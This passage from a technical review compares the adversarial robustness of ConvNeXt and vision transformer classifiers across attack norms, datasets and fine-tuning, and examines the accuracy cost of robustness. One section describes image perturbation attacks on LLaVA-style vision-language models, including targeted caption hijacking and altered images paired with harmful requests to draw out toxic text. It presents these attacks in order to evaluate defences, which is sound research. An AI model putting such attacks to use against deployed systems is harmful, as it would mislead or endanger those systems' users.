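| Debenedetti and colleagues: ConvNeXt-T, XCiT-S12 | Close | Both random | Same | Same | ConvNeXt by 2.7 |
| Singh and colleagues: ConvNeXt-T, ViT-S, both with ConvStem | ConvNeXt has 25% more weights | Both ImageNet | Same | Same | ConvNeXt by 1.4 |
| Singh and colleagues: ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B, both with ConvStem | Close | Both ImageNet | Same | Same | ConvNeXt by 1.5 |
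| Liu and colleagues: ConvNeXt-B, Swin-B | Nearly equal | Not specified | Apparently same | Same | Swin by 0.3 |

The two largest leads come from comparisons that used different training recipes for the two architectures or much older convolutional designs. In the last four rows, which are better controlled, no lead exceeds 2.7 points and the transformer never leads by a meaningful margin.

Using the same recipe for both networks can be unfair, because it can suit one and ruin the other. ResNet-50 collapsed with DeiT's optimiser, and heavy augmentation reversed the ranking of ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S. A better comparison would fix the resources (weights, computation, data, epochs and attack steps) and put equal effort into finding the best optimiser, augmentation and weight decay for each architecture. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* comes closest to this, but only for fine-tuning on small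 datasets. Nobody has published such a search on ImageNet, and it would take a lot of computation, since Debenedetti and colleagues had to use a tenth of the images to tune a single architecture.

Zhang and colleagues add that these comparisons measure final accuracy and do not analyse what attention does during adversarial training. There is therefore no good theoretical reason to expect either architecture to do better. For ℓ∞ robustness on ImageNet, ConvNeXt is the slightly safer choice, mainly because it is less sensitive to the stem and needs fewer epochs to train well. If a project needs a transformer for other reasons, a Swin or a ViT with a ConvStem performs almost as well.

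## Does the robustness carry over to other attacks and other tasks?

ConvNeXt is slightly more robust than the plain vision transformer to ℓ∞ attacks, the kind both networks were trained against. Under attacks limited in other norms, the vision transformer is more robust, and the gap between large networks is wider. Robustness to one kind of change is weak evidence of robustness to another. It is also weak evidence that a network will remain robust on a new dataset or as part of a larger system.

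### Why ℓ∞ training need not protect against other norms

An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, and an ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the sum of their squares. Both of these let the attacker change a few values a lot and leave most of the image alone. Singh and colleagues test on ImageNet images of 150,528 values each, with an ℓ2 budget of 2 and an ℓ1 budget of 75.

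| Budget | Values the attacker can change by 4/255 | Values the attacker can move from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ = 4/255 | 150,528 | 0 |
| ℓ2 = 2 | 16,256 | 4 |
| ℓ1 = 75 | 4,781 | 75 |

None of these sets of changes contains another. A network that resisted every ℓ∞ change of up to 4/255 would be guaranteed to resist ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes only up to size 4/255, which is about 128 times smaller than the ℓ2 budget and 4,800 times smaller than the ℓ1 budget.

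The gradient shows what ℓ∞ training leaves exposed. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and the loss is roughly linear, the most that each attacker can add to the loss is

$$\epsilon_\infty\|g\|_1,\qquad \epsilon_2\|g\|_2,\qquad \epsilon_1\|g\|_\infty .$$

Training against ℓ∞ attacks therefore pushes down the sum of the gradient's absolute values, but the same sum can come from a gradient spread over the whole image or one concentrated on a few pixels. If the sum is 1, the ℓ∞ attacker can add 0.016 to the loss in either case. The ℓ1 attacker can add only 0.0005 if the gradient is spread evenly, but up to 1 if it is concentrated on 75 values that have room to change.

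Ordinarily trained networks are so fragile that ℓ1 attackers don't need to concentrate their changes. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) limited how much an ℓ1 attack could change any single value. Without this limit, APGD with an ℓ1 budget of 20 fooled an ordinary ViT-B on 63.5% of the images it had classified correctly. With the change to each value capped at 4/255, APGD fooled it on 67.25%.

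The capped attack stays inside the ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, so ℓ∞ training should teach a network to resist it. An attacker should then gain more from concentrated changes. Shirian and colleagues report that the effect of the cap varies more among adversarially trained networks, which fits this expectation but doesn't confirm it. Every capped change is also allowed without the cap, so the rise from 63.5% to 67.25% means that the uncapped attack missed some adversarial examples. ℓ1 tests can therefore overstate robustness.

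### Results under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks

Singh and colleagues ran AutoAttack in all three norms on networks they had trained only against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. These are the results after 300 epochs.

| Network | ℓ∞ = 4/255 | ℓ2 = 2 | ℓ1 = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 44.2% | 36.6% | 14.9% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with ConvStem | 45.9% | 49.2% | 27.9% |
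| ConvNeXt-T | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |

Some robustness carries over to other attacks, and the stem has a large effect on how much. Replacing the PatchStem with convolutions added 4.1 points to ViT-S under ℓ∞ attacks, but 12.9 under ℓ2 and 11.6 under ℓ1. ConvNeXt-T gained less than a point under ℓ∞ and about ten under each of the other norms.

Among larger networks, the plain transformer generalises best to other attacks. After 250 epochs, ViT-B with a ConvStem reached 56.3% under ℓ2 and 32.1% under ℓ1, compared with 49.1% and 23.3% for ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem, although it was 1.5 points behind under ℓ∞. The reason is probably that it keeps a single grid size throughout, as the other networks that generalise best do, rather than that it uses attention. Liu's Swin-B has attention but scored 47.9% and 23.9%, much like ConvNeXt-B, while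 the small Isotropic ConvNeXt has no attention and did about as well as ViT-S. Nobody has yet tested this explanation on a large isotropic convolutional network.

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the ConvStem had mixed effects on larger transformers' robustness to unseen attacks, although they present it as a consistent improvement. After 50 epochs, it raised ViT-B's ℓ2 accuracy from 52.1% to 54.4% but lowered its ℓ1 accuracy from 33.1% to 31.2%. ViT-M also gained under ℓ2 and lost about one percentage point under ℓ1. The very large gains for ViT-S may partly reflect an unusually weak baseline, because other groups got quite different results from the same architecture.

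| ViT-S, trained against ℓ∞ only | ℓ∞ = 4/255 | ℓ2 = 2 | ℓ1 = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 36.6% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| Mao and colleagues | 39.2% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Singh and colleagues | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |

All three networks have a PatchStem. Bai's is the least robust under ℓ∞ but the most robust in the other two norms, so the training recipe must matter as well as the stem. A recipe chosen only by its ℓ∞ score can easily do poorly against other attacks. When Singh and colleagues extended the training of ViT-S from 50 to 300 epochs, it gained 4.8 points under ℓ∞ and 0.2 under ℓ2 but lost 1.1 under ℓ1. Heavy augmentation added 0.1 points under ℓ∞, 2.8 under ℓ2 and 3.6 under ℓ1, which is the best argument for using it on a plain transformer.

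The GELU ResNet-50 that tied with DeiT-S in Bai's comparison had only 18.2% robust accuracy under ℓ2 attacks and 3.9% under ℓ1, 23 and 18 points below DeiT-S. But the ConvNeXt-T that Debenedetti and colleagues trained reached 45.3% and 21.8%, within a point of their XCiT-S12, so the weakness seems to come from older convolutional designs rather than convolution itself.

Why the stem has such an effect is an open question. The ViT-S stem with strides of 4, 4, 1 and 1 gained only 0.1 points under ℓ∞, but 8.4 under ℓ2 and 16.7 under ℓ1, the largest ℓ1 gain of any stem tested. What helps against concentrated changes therefore differs at least partly from what helps against ℓ∞ attacks. On ConvNeXt-T, two layers of 3-by-3 filters raised ℓ2 accuracy from 38.1% to 47.8%, while a stem that began with 7-by-7 filters raised it by less than a point, although stems of that kind worked as well as any on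 ViT-S.

Anyone who cares mainly about ℓ2 attacks can train against them directly. Debenedetti and colleagues did so with a budget of 3, and their light recipe again did better than the canonical one, by 39.9% to 29.4% for XCiT-S12 and by 36.2% to 31.1% for DeiT-S. ConvNeXt-T collapsed under the canonical recipe and reached 41.4% under the light one. Singh and colleagues tested with a smaller budget, so we can't use these figures to work out how much a network loses by training in the wrong norm. Training against several norms at once usually gives less robustness in each norm than training for that norm alone.

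### Larger budgets, patches and corruptions

Robustness extends more predictably to a larger budget in the same norm. The robust accuracy of the 250-epoch ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem fell from 56.1% at 4/255 to 30.4% at 8/255, a budget it had never trained against. Singh and colleagues trained a 50-epoch version of the same network for 25 more epochs at 8/255, and it reached 33.2% at that budget. This was about three points higher than the 250-epoch network, but clean accuracy was lower, at 71.7% compared with 75.9%. The comparison would be cleaner if both results came from the same starting network, and the result may differ for transformers.

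Patch attacks, which can change a small area by any amount, are much further from the training conditions. Turning one 16-by-16-pixel square from black to white changes 768 values by 1 each. The ℓ1 change is 768, about ten times the budget in the tables above, and the ℓ2 change is 27.7, about fourteen times the budget. Good results at those budgets therefore don't show that a model is robust to patches. Results for ordinarily trained networks don't answer the question either, because in comparisons of transformers and ResNets cited by Singh and colleagues, the ranking depended on the type of attack.

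A network in a camera will encounter corruptions such as blur, noise and fog more often than attacks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tested adversarially trained transformers on corrupted images, but its ranking combines those results with its other results.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training on one corruption helps with another. Despite the title, it uses Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise at a fixed strength, not worst-case attacks computed from gradients. The researchers fine-tuned an ordinary ViT-B on 10,000 corrupted ImageNet images at a time and tested it on 1,000 new ones.

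Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. It made little or no difference on noisy images, and fine-tuning on noise made little or no difference on blurred ones. Accuracy on unaltered images barely changed. With 1,000 test images, the experiment could have missed a gain of two or three points, but not one as large as the gain on blurred images. This is reasonable evidence that a network has to train on each fixed corruption to become robust to it. It is only weak evidence about ℓ∞ adversarial training, where the perturbation changes with the network and with every image.

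Gao and colleagues also found that, after fine-tuning, the correct class became the top prediction in an earlier layer. But when they broke the network's activations down into features from a large dictionary, the features of a clean image and its blurred copy were about as similar as before fine-tuning. The network may have learned to use its existing features better under blur without learning more stable ones, which would fit with the robustness not transferring to noise.

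### Fine-tuning on other datasets

A network for a new task usually starts from ImageNet weights. Debenedetti and colleagues took networks trained adversarially on ImageNet at 8/255 and fine-tuned them for 20 epochs on Caltech-101 (photographs of objects in 101 categories) and Oxford Flowers (102 kinds of flower). They fine-tuned once with one-step attacks at 8/255 and once with ordinary training. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

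| Network | Fine-tuning | Caltech-101 | Oxford Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 81.38 / 34.49 | 74.51 / 32.75 |
| XCiT-S12, canonical recipe | Adversarial | 86.18 / 58.84 | 76.26 / 42.42 |
| XCiT-S12, light recipe | Adversarial | 87.59 / 61.74 | 82.86 / 47.91 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 86.97 / 7.56 | 86.28 / 1.96 |
| XCiT-S12, canonical recipe | Ordinary | 89.92 / 0.96 | 88.13 / 0.99 |
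| XCiT-S12, light recipe | Ordinary | 90.36 / 17.12 | 91.65 / 5.71 |

Twenty epochs of ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the robustness. The better XCiT-S12 had 61.74% robust accuracy on Caltech-101 after adversarial fine-tuning but only 17.12% after ordinary fine-tuning. On Oxford Flowers the figures were 47.91% and 5.71%. The paper is not entirely clear about the starting weights for the ordinary runs, but they probably came from adversarial training, because 17% under AutoAttack at 8/255 would be very surprising without it. Starting from a robust network is therefore not enough, and the fine-tuning on new data has to be adversarial too.

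XCiT-S12's lead over ResNet-50 is larger after fine-tuning on other datasets than it is on ImageNet. At 8/255, XCiT-S12 scored 25.0% on ImageNet and ResNet-50 scored 19.7%, a gap of 5.3 points, but XCiT led by 27 points on Caltech-101 and 15 on Oxford Flowers. The fine-tuning recipe may explain part of this difference, because Debenedetti and colleagues developed it for XCiT and it may suit a ResNet badly. Newer convolutional networks can transfer well. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem on Oxford Flowers and it reached 50.89%, three points above XCiT-S12, while their ConvNeXt-B reached 54.77%.

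On CIFAR-100, which has much smaller images, ConvNeXt-T and XCiT-S12 had almost equal robust accuracy (32.30% and 32.19%), though ConvNeXt-T's clean accuracy was five points higher. XCiT-L12 reached 35.08% robust accuracy, slightly above ConvNeXt-B's 34.24%.

### Robust encoders in vision-language models

A multimodal model such as LLaVA answers questions about pictures by joining a vision transformer to a language model. The vision transformer, called the image encoder, turns the picture into tokens, and a small projection layer converts each token into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. The language model then processes these vectors together with the question. The usual encoder comes from CLIP and has no adversarial training.

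The attacker can use gradients through the whole system. If p is the question and y₁, …, y_T are the words of a correct answer, the attack looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P\big(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,x+\delta,\,p\big),$$

the change to the image x that makes the correct answer least likely. The text stays the same.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) built versions of LLaVA with different encoders. FARE and Sim-CLIP are CLIP encoders adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet to keep their outputs close to those of the original CLIP. The ViT-B is an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G were trained first on attacked web images with captions and then on attacked ImageNet images, while AdvXLCLIP-L had only the first stage.

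The table gives averages over two captioning datasets (COCO and Flickr30k) and four question-answering datasets (VQAv2, TextVQA, VizWiz and OKVQA), with 500 images from each. Captions receive a CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100. The attack at 4/255 is APGD with one reference caption. The attack at 8/255 is a stronger ensemble that uses several reference answers, then attacks the images that withstood it again at higher numerical precision.

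| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 55.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 49.4 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 36.6 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-H | 82.9 | 70.7 | 32.9 | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 73.6 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
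| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 81.5 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

A robust encoder makes the whole model much harder to attack, even though the language model has had no adversarial training. AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the CLIP encoder and nearly matches it on clean images. It also beats the larger AdvXL encoders, so their final training stage, on ImageNet classes, seems to have done harm. The huge version gives more direct evidence, scoring 44.2 on attacked captions without the ImageNet stage and 32.9 with it. On TextVQA, where the model has to read text in pictures, clean accuracy was 42.3% without that stage and 21.0% with it, probably because classifying objects rarely depends on lettering.

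Malik and colleagues conclude that learning from captions is the critical factor and that scale without captions is not enough. Their evidence does not establish the second claim. Their example of training without captions is the ViT-B, a small model trained only on ImageNet. None of their encoders had adversarial training on billions of images without captions, so the effects of scale and captions cannot be separated. The comparison with FARE and Sim-CLIP has the same problem, because they also saw far fewer images than AdvXL. Malik and colleagues argue that keeping the outputs of FARE and Sim-CLIP close to CLIP's limits their robustness. It may, but the smaller training set could explain much of the gap.

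They also adversarially trained the combined model while it learned to follow instructions, using three-step attacks at 4/255. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, the clean captioning score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and performance under the ensemble attack was still zero. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the captioning score under attack rose from 41.6 to 43.5 and question accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2%, while the clean captioning score fell by 4.0 points and clean question accuracy by 2.5.

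Clean pre-trained weights are a good start for adversarially training a classifier, but they failed here, probably because classifier training updates every layer, whereas LLaVA's default training updates only the projection layer and the language model. If the encoder stays fragile, these later parts receive badly distorted tokens and can't recover what the attack removed. Updating a robust encoder during this stage lowered the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

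The robustness extends to attacks that aim for a specific output. A 10,000-step attack, tested on 25 COCO images with three target captions each, made the CLIP-based model produce the attacker's caption almost every time. FARE partly resisted the attack at 4/255 and mostly failed at 8/255, while the models built on AdvXLCLIP-L stayed robust at both. These models also produced much less toxic text when the attacker paired an altered image with a harmful request, although their training had included no such attacks.

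Adding random noise to each image before the encoder processes it is a defence that takes less compute than adversarial training. It raised the CLIP-based model's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, even when the attacker averaged the gradient over many random draws. But Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the noise does not protect against a fully white-box attacker who adapts to the defence, so it cannot replace a robust encoder.

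## How much clean accuracy does robustness cost, and why?

To measure how much clean accuracy a network loses in becoming robust, we need to compare it with the same architecture after ordinary training. Most papers on robustness don't report the clean accuracy of the ordinarily trained network. Debenedetti and colleagues report it for three sizes of XCiT, which they also trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs without attacks.

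| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training at 4/255 | Loss in percentage points | Loss as a share of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 80.36% | 72.34% | 8.0 | 10.0% |
| XCiT-M12 | 81.71% | 74.04% | 7.7 | 9.4% |
| XCiT-L12 | 82.65% | 73.76% | 8.9 | 10.8% |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 8 to 9 percentage points. Debenedetti and colleagues put the loss at about 10%, which is right as a relative drop but too high in percentage points. The change looks larger in terms of error rate. XCiT-S12's error on unaltered photographs rises from 19.6% to 27.7%, so it makes about 40% more mistakes.

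The two columns probably come from different test sets. The adversarial figures are all multiples of 0.02, which fits the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses, while the ordinary figures fit the full 50,000. The mismatch could shift each loss by about a point, so the differences between the three sizes mean little.

### The choice of baseline

Debenedetti and colleagues also trained four small networks with and without attacks under two recipes. The canonical recipe works better for ordinary training and the light recipe for adversarial training, so there are two sensible ways to measure the loss in clean accuracy.

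| Network | Ordinary, canonical recipe | Ordinary, light recipe | Adversarial, light recipe | Loss, best recipe for each | Loss, light recipe for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 80.53% | 78.96% | 72.34% | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| DeiT-S | 74.61% | 73.38% | 66.80% | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 79.87% | 77.70% | 71.64% | 8.2 | 6.1 |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 76.84% | 75.74% | 66.16% | 10.7 | 9.6 |

For the first three networks, the best robust version is about 8 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary version. When both versions are trained with the same recipe, the difference is between 6 and 7 points, which isolates the effect of the attacks. The remainder is the accuracy that the canonical recipe adds in ordinary training. XCiT's developers reported a higher baseline of 82.0% for XCiT-S12. The robust version is 9.7 points below that, though it might also have improved with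 a longer run.

ConvNeXt-T loses about as much as the two transformers, so attention doesn't seem to be the cause. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same or the closest architecture. The robust networks had a similar average loss, 8.5 points of clean accuracy, with individual results ranging from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. Some of Bunzel's baselines used the original published weights when better ones existed, so the average loss would be larger against current ordinary training.

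On the smaller datasets, many of Bunzel's baselines have an architecture related to the robust network's, but not identical to it. Among exact matches, the average loss in clean accuracy at 8/255 was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but ten times as many classes. These averages may understate the loss, because many robust CIFAR networks trained on extra images that the baselines did not have.

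The loss in clean accuracy also depends heavily on the attack budget. After adversarial training on ImageNet at 8/255, XCiT-S12 had 63.46% clean accuracy. This was 16.9 points lower than with ordinary training, about twice the loss at 4/255. On CIFAR-10, networks in Bunzel's comparison lost only 3.5 points on average when trained against ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5. Those attacks are less than a third the size of an ℓ∞ attack that changes every value by 8/255, which has an ℓ2 length of 1.74.

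### Fine-tuned networks

Debenedetti and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning at 8/255 left XCiT-S12's clean accuracy 2.77 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning did on Caltech-101, and 8.79 points lower on Oxford Flowers. ResNet-50 lost more, 5.59 and 11.77 points. The loss may be larger on Flowers because telling similar species apart depends on small details, which an attacker can change more easily than an object's outline.

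These figures probably understate how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. The ordinary runs also seem to have started from adversarially pre-trained weights, so the comparison leaves out any clean accuracy lost during pre-training. A complete comparison would include a model trained without adversarial examples from the start.

### A baseline for AdvXL

The two largest AdvXL networks, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, both reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet. This is higher than XCiT-L12 reached when trained without attacks, but AdvXL used over a billion extra images, so XCiT-L12 isn't a fair baseline. Wang and colleagues list no network trained through the same three stages without attacks.

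Comparing AdvXL's ViT-H with other large networks gives a rough range for the loss in clean accuracy. BeiT-L, an ordinary vision transformer that Debenedetti and colleagues used in another experiment, has 87.48% clean accuracy. An ordinary ViT-H trained on AdvXL's data would probably do better, because ViT-H is larger and AdvXL finished training at 336 pixels, while BeiT-L takes 224-pixel images. This suggests a loss of at least 3.6 points. The best ImageNet network in Bunzel's reference list reaches 91.0%, which gives an upper estimate of 7.1 points.

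The LLaVA experiments also suggest that the loss is modest at this scale, since an AdvXL encoder nearly matched an ordinary CLIP encoder of the same size on clean images. But the two encoders differ in more than the attacks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attacks either. Repeating AdvXL's training without the attacks would isolate it, and would take much less computation than the original training.

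### Splitting the error

The identity behind TRADES splits robust error into natural error (mistakes on clean images) and boundary error (clean accuracy minus robust accuracy). For XCiT-S12 on ImageNet at 4/255, taking the robust accuracy of the ordinary network as zero, the split is:

| Training | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 80.4% | 100% |
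| Adversarial, canonical recipe | 28.3% | 43.0% | 71.3% |
| With ε-warm-up | 28.0% | 42.6% | 70.6% |
| With light augmentation as well | 28.3% | 32.9% | 61.2% |
| With weight decay of 0.5 as well | 27.7% | 30.6% | 58.2% |

Adversarial training under the final recipe adds 8 points of natural error and removes about 50 points of boundary error. Improvements to the recipe gained 13.1 points, 12.4 of them from lower boundary error, so they hardly reduced the loss in clean accuracy.

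The identity holds for every classifier, so it can't explain why natural error rises. Several competing explanations for the rise differ on whether more data or a larger network could remove it.

### Fragile features

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

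With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label y only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, which makes the sign of the average wrong 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.06 cannot flip the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1.

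| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

Combining the features more cleverly doesn't help. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's clean error is at most δ, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs. A classifier with 1% error can misclassify at most a fifth of these, so on the rest it must follow the weak features over the strong one. The attacker can take any of the other 95% of inputs and make the weak features look as they would in the opposite class. These inputs then look just like inputs from that class whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier gets at least four fifths of them wrong. After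 the attack, at most 19% of all inputs are still classified correctly.

More data can't help here, because the limit applies even to a classifier that knows the true distribution. It is less certain whether photographs behave this way. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained on MNIST, where the ordinary classifier used even weakly informative pixels and the robust one ignored them. When they trained ordinary classifiers on selected pixels, adding less informative pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. They also note that a deep network may rely on fragile features even when accurate and robust ones exist, in which case the loss comes from what the network learns rather than from the data.

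*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar loss for a simplified transformer, which has no softmax and classifies a new point using labelled examples in its input. Each class is a Gaussian cloud. Even with unlimited training tasks and examples, adversarial training leaves a fixed amount of extra clean error except in a special case, because the best direction for separating clean points is generally different from the best direction for separating attacked ones. The result may not apply to photographs, whose classes may not overlap as Gaussian clouds always do.

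### Separated and touching classes

Clean accuracy and robustness do not conflict if images from different classes are always far enough apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), by Yang and colleagues, calls data r-separated if any two images from different classes are more than 2r apart, and proves that a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy at budget r then exists. An attacker who moves an image by at most r leaves it within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is always right. Its score can also change gradually between the classes, so it need not be sensitive to small changes in the image.

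Zhang and colleagues, who proposed TRADES, give an example where the classes touch. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between two classes on neighbouring intervals of length ε. The classifier that follows the true labels makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker who can move each point by up to ε can push every point across a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is useless, but its robust error is lower because it is wrong half the time with or without an attack.

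The result depends on the ratio of the budget to the width of the intervals. If the budget were only a tenth of the width, an attacker could reach a boundary from about 20% of the points, so the accurate classifier would have about 20% robust error, compared with 50% for the useless one.

Some evidence bears on which example is closer to real images. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255, only about 7% of the test set, no longer clearly showed their labelled object. The classes do seem to touch for those images, so some loss may be unavoidable at that budget. But CIFAR-10 images are tiny. The problem is probably rarer on 224-pixel photographs at 4/255, and it seems unlikely to explain a loss of 8 points.

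The theorem also doesn't show how to find the accurate and robust classifier in practice. Its construction uses the distance to every possible image of each class, but a real network has only a finite training set. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the main difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise well from such limited data. Its experiments mostly use networks whose outputs can't change by more than their inputs do. This makes it possible to prove a lower limit on robust accuracy, but such networks are quite different from the transformers considered here.

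### Limited data

Raghunathan and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) that robust training can lower clean accuracy simply because it needs more examples. In their toy problem, the correct function is a staircase, flat around each training point and rising in between. Given only a few points, standard training fits a straight line through them, which is nearly right everywhere. Robust training must also fit a curve that is flat around each point, and the smoothest such curve can be badly wrong where there are no examples. With enough points to cover the whole range, robust training would learn the staircase and do better than the straight line.

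The additional data points don't need human labels. In robust self-training, an ordinarily trained model labels extra inputs, and the robust model then trains on them. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that this method removes the trade-off in linear regression. On CIFAR-10, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training for every number of labelled images tested, though this doesn't show that it matches the clean accuracy of ordinary training.

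The two accounts predict different effects of more data, and the early measurements don't agree. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and robust networks shrinks as the training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when there were very few images, most clearly on MNIST, but that the robust networks fell behind with more images. Both could be right over different ranges of training set size. With very little data, adversarial examples may act as useful data augmentation. The ordinary network then improves faster as images are added, and the robust one may catch up only with far more images than either group used.

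### Limited capacity

A third explanation is that the network is too simple. A robust classifier has to give the same answer throughout the neighbourhood of every image, which can require a more complicated decision boundary. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, summarise a result by Nakkiran for linear classifiers on one particular problem:

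$$(\text{robust error})+(\text{clean error})^{\gamma}\ \ge\ 1 \quad\text{for some }\gamma>0 .$$

If γ were 0.5, for example, a clean error of 1% would mean a robust error of at least 90%. Nakkiran attributes this tradeoff to the restriction to simple classifiers rather than to robustness itself.

Morris and colleagues examine the opposite extreme, a classifier for two classes that can take any shape. They compare the best robust classifier with the Bayes classifier, which picks the more likely class at every point. If the class densities change smoothly and cross cleanly at the boundary, the largest distance between the two classifiers' regions is

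$$d\ \le\ \begin{cases} C\sqrt{\varepsilon} & \text{if the Bayes boundary may have corners,}\\ C\,\varepsilon & \text{if it is smooth.}\end{cases}$$

The distance bounds don't translate directly into lost accuracy, because the two classes are almost equally likely near the Bayes boundary, so moving the boundary slightly adds little clean error. By a rough calculation, a shift of d adds clean error in proportion to d², which is proportional to ε with corners and to ε² without them. A flexible classifier should therefore lose very little clean accuracy when the perturbation budget is small enough.

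A perturbation limit of 4/255 is probably not small enough in this sense. In the smooth case, the constant C grows in proportion to the number of input values, which is 150,528 for an ImageNet photograph. The finite-data version of the theorem is even further from practice, because it requires at least about ε^(−1.5d) training images, where d is now the number of input values. For ImageNet, this number has more than 400,000 digits. The theorem is good evidence that robustness and accuracy need not conflict in principle, but it can't be used to predict how much accuracy a real transformer will lose.

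Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric picture of what a robust network has to learn. For each class they collect images that a network assigns to it with over 90% confidence, starting from random noise. They then estimate how many dimensions these images fill. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the main directions, one of their measures is

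$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

This measure of dimension equals 1 if all the variation lies along a single line and n if it is spread evenly over n directions. For the class regions of an ordinary WideResNet on CIFAR-10, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. With regions of such high dimension, nearly every image is close to the region of every class, which makes attacks easy. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust.

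This fits the capacity account, since excluding so much of image space while keeping the real images should be harder than ordinary classification. But Salvatore and colleagues don't measure the loss in clean accuracy. Their fixed confidence threshold also complicates the comparison, because robust networks typically have only 60% to 70% confidence even on test images they classify correctly.

### Which explanation fits the transformer results

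| Explanation | Can the loss disappear? | Evidence from transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile features or touching classes | Only at a smaller budget | The loss roughly doubles from 4/255 to 8/255 |
| Limited data | Yes, with enough training images | Extra images greatly raise clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and AdvXL's loss is probably smaller than XCiT's |
| Limited capacity | Yes, with a large enough network | The loss does not shrink from XCiT-S12 to XCiT-L12 |

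The effect of the perturbation budget doesn't help us choose between these explanations. It is consistent with all of them, because a larger budget also requires more data and a more complicated decision boundary.

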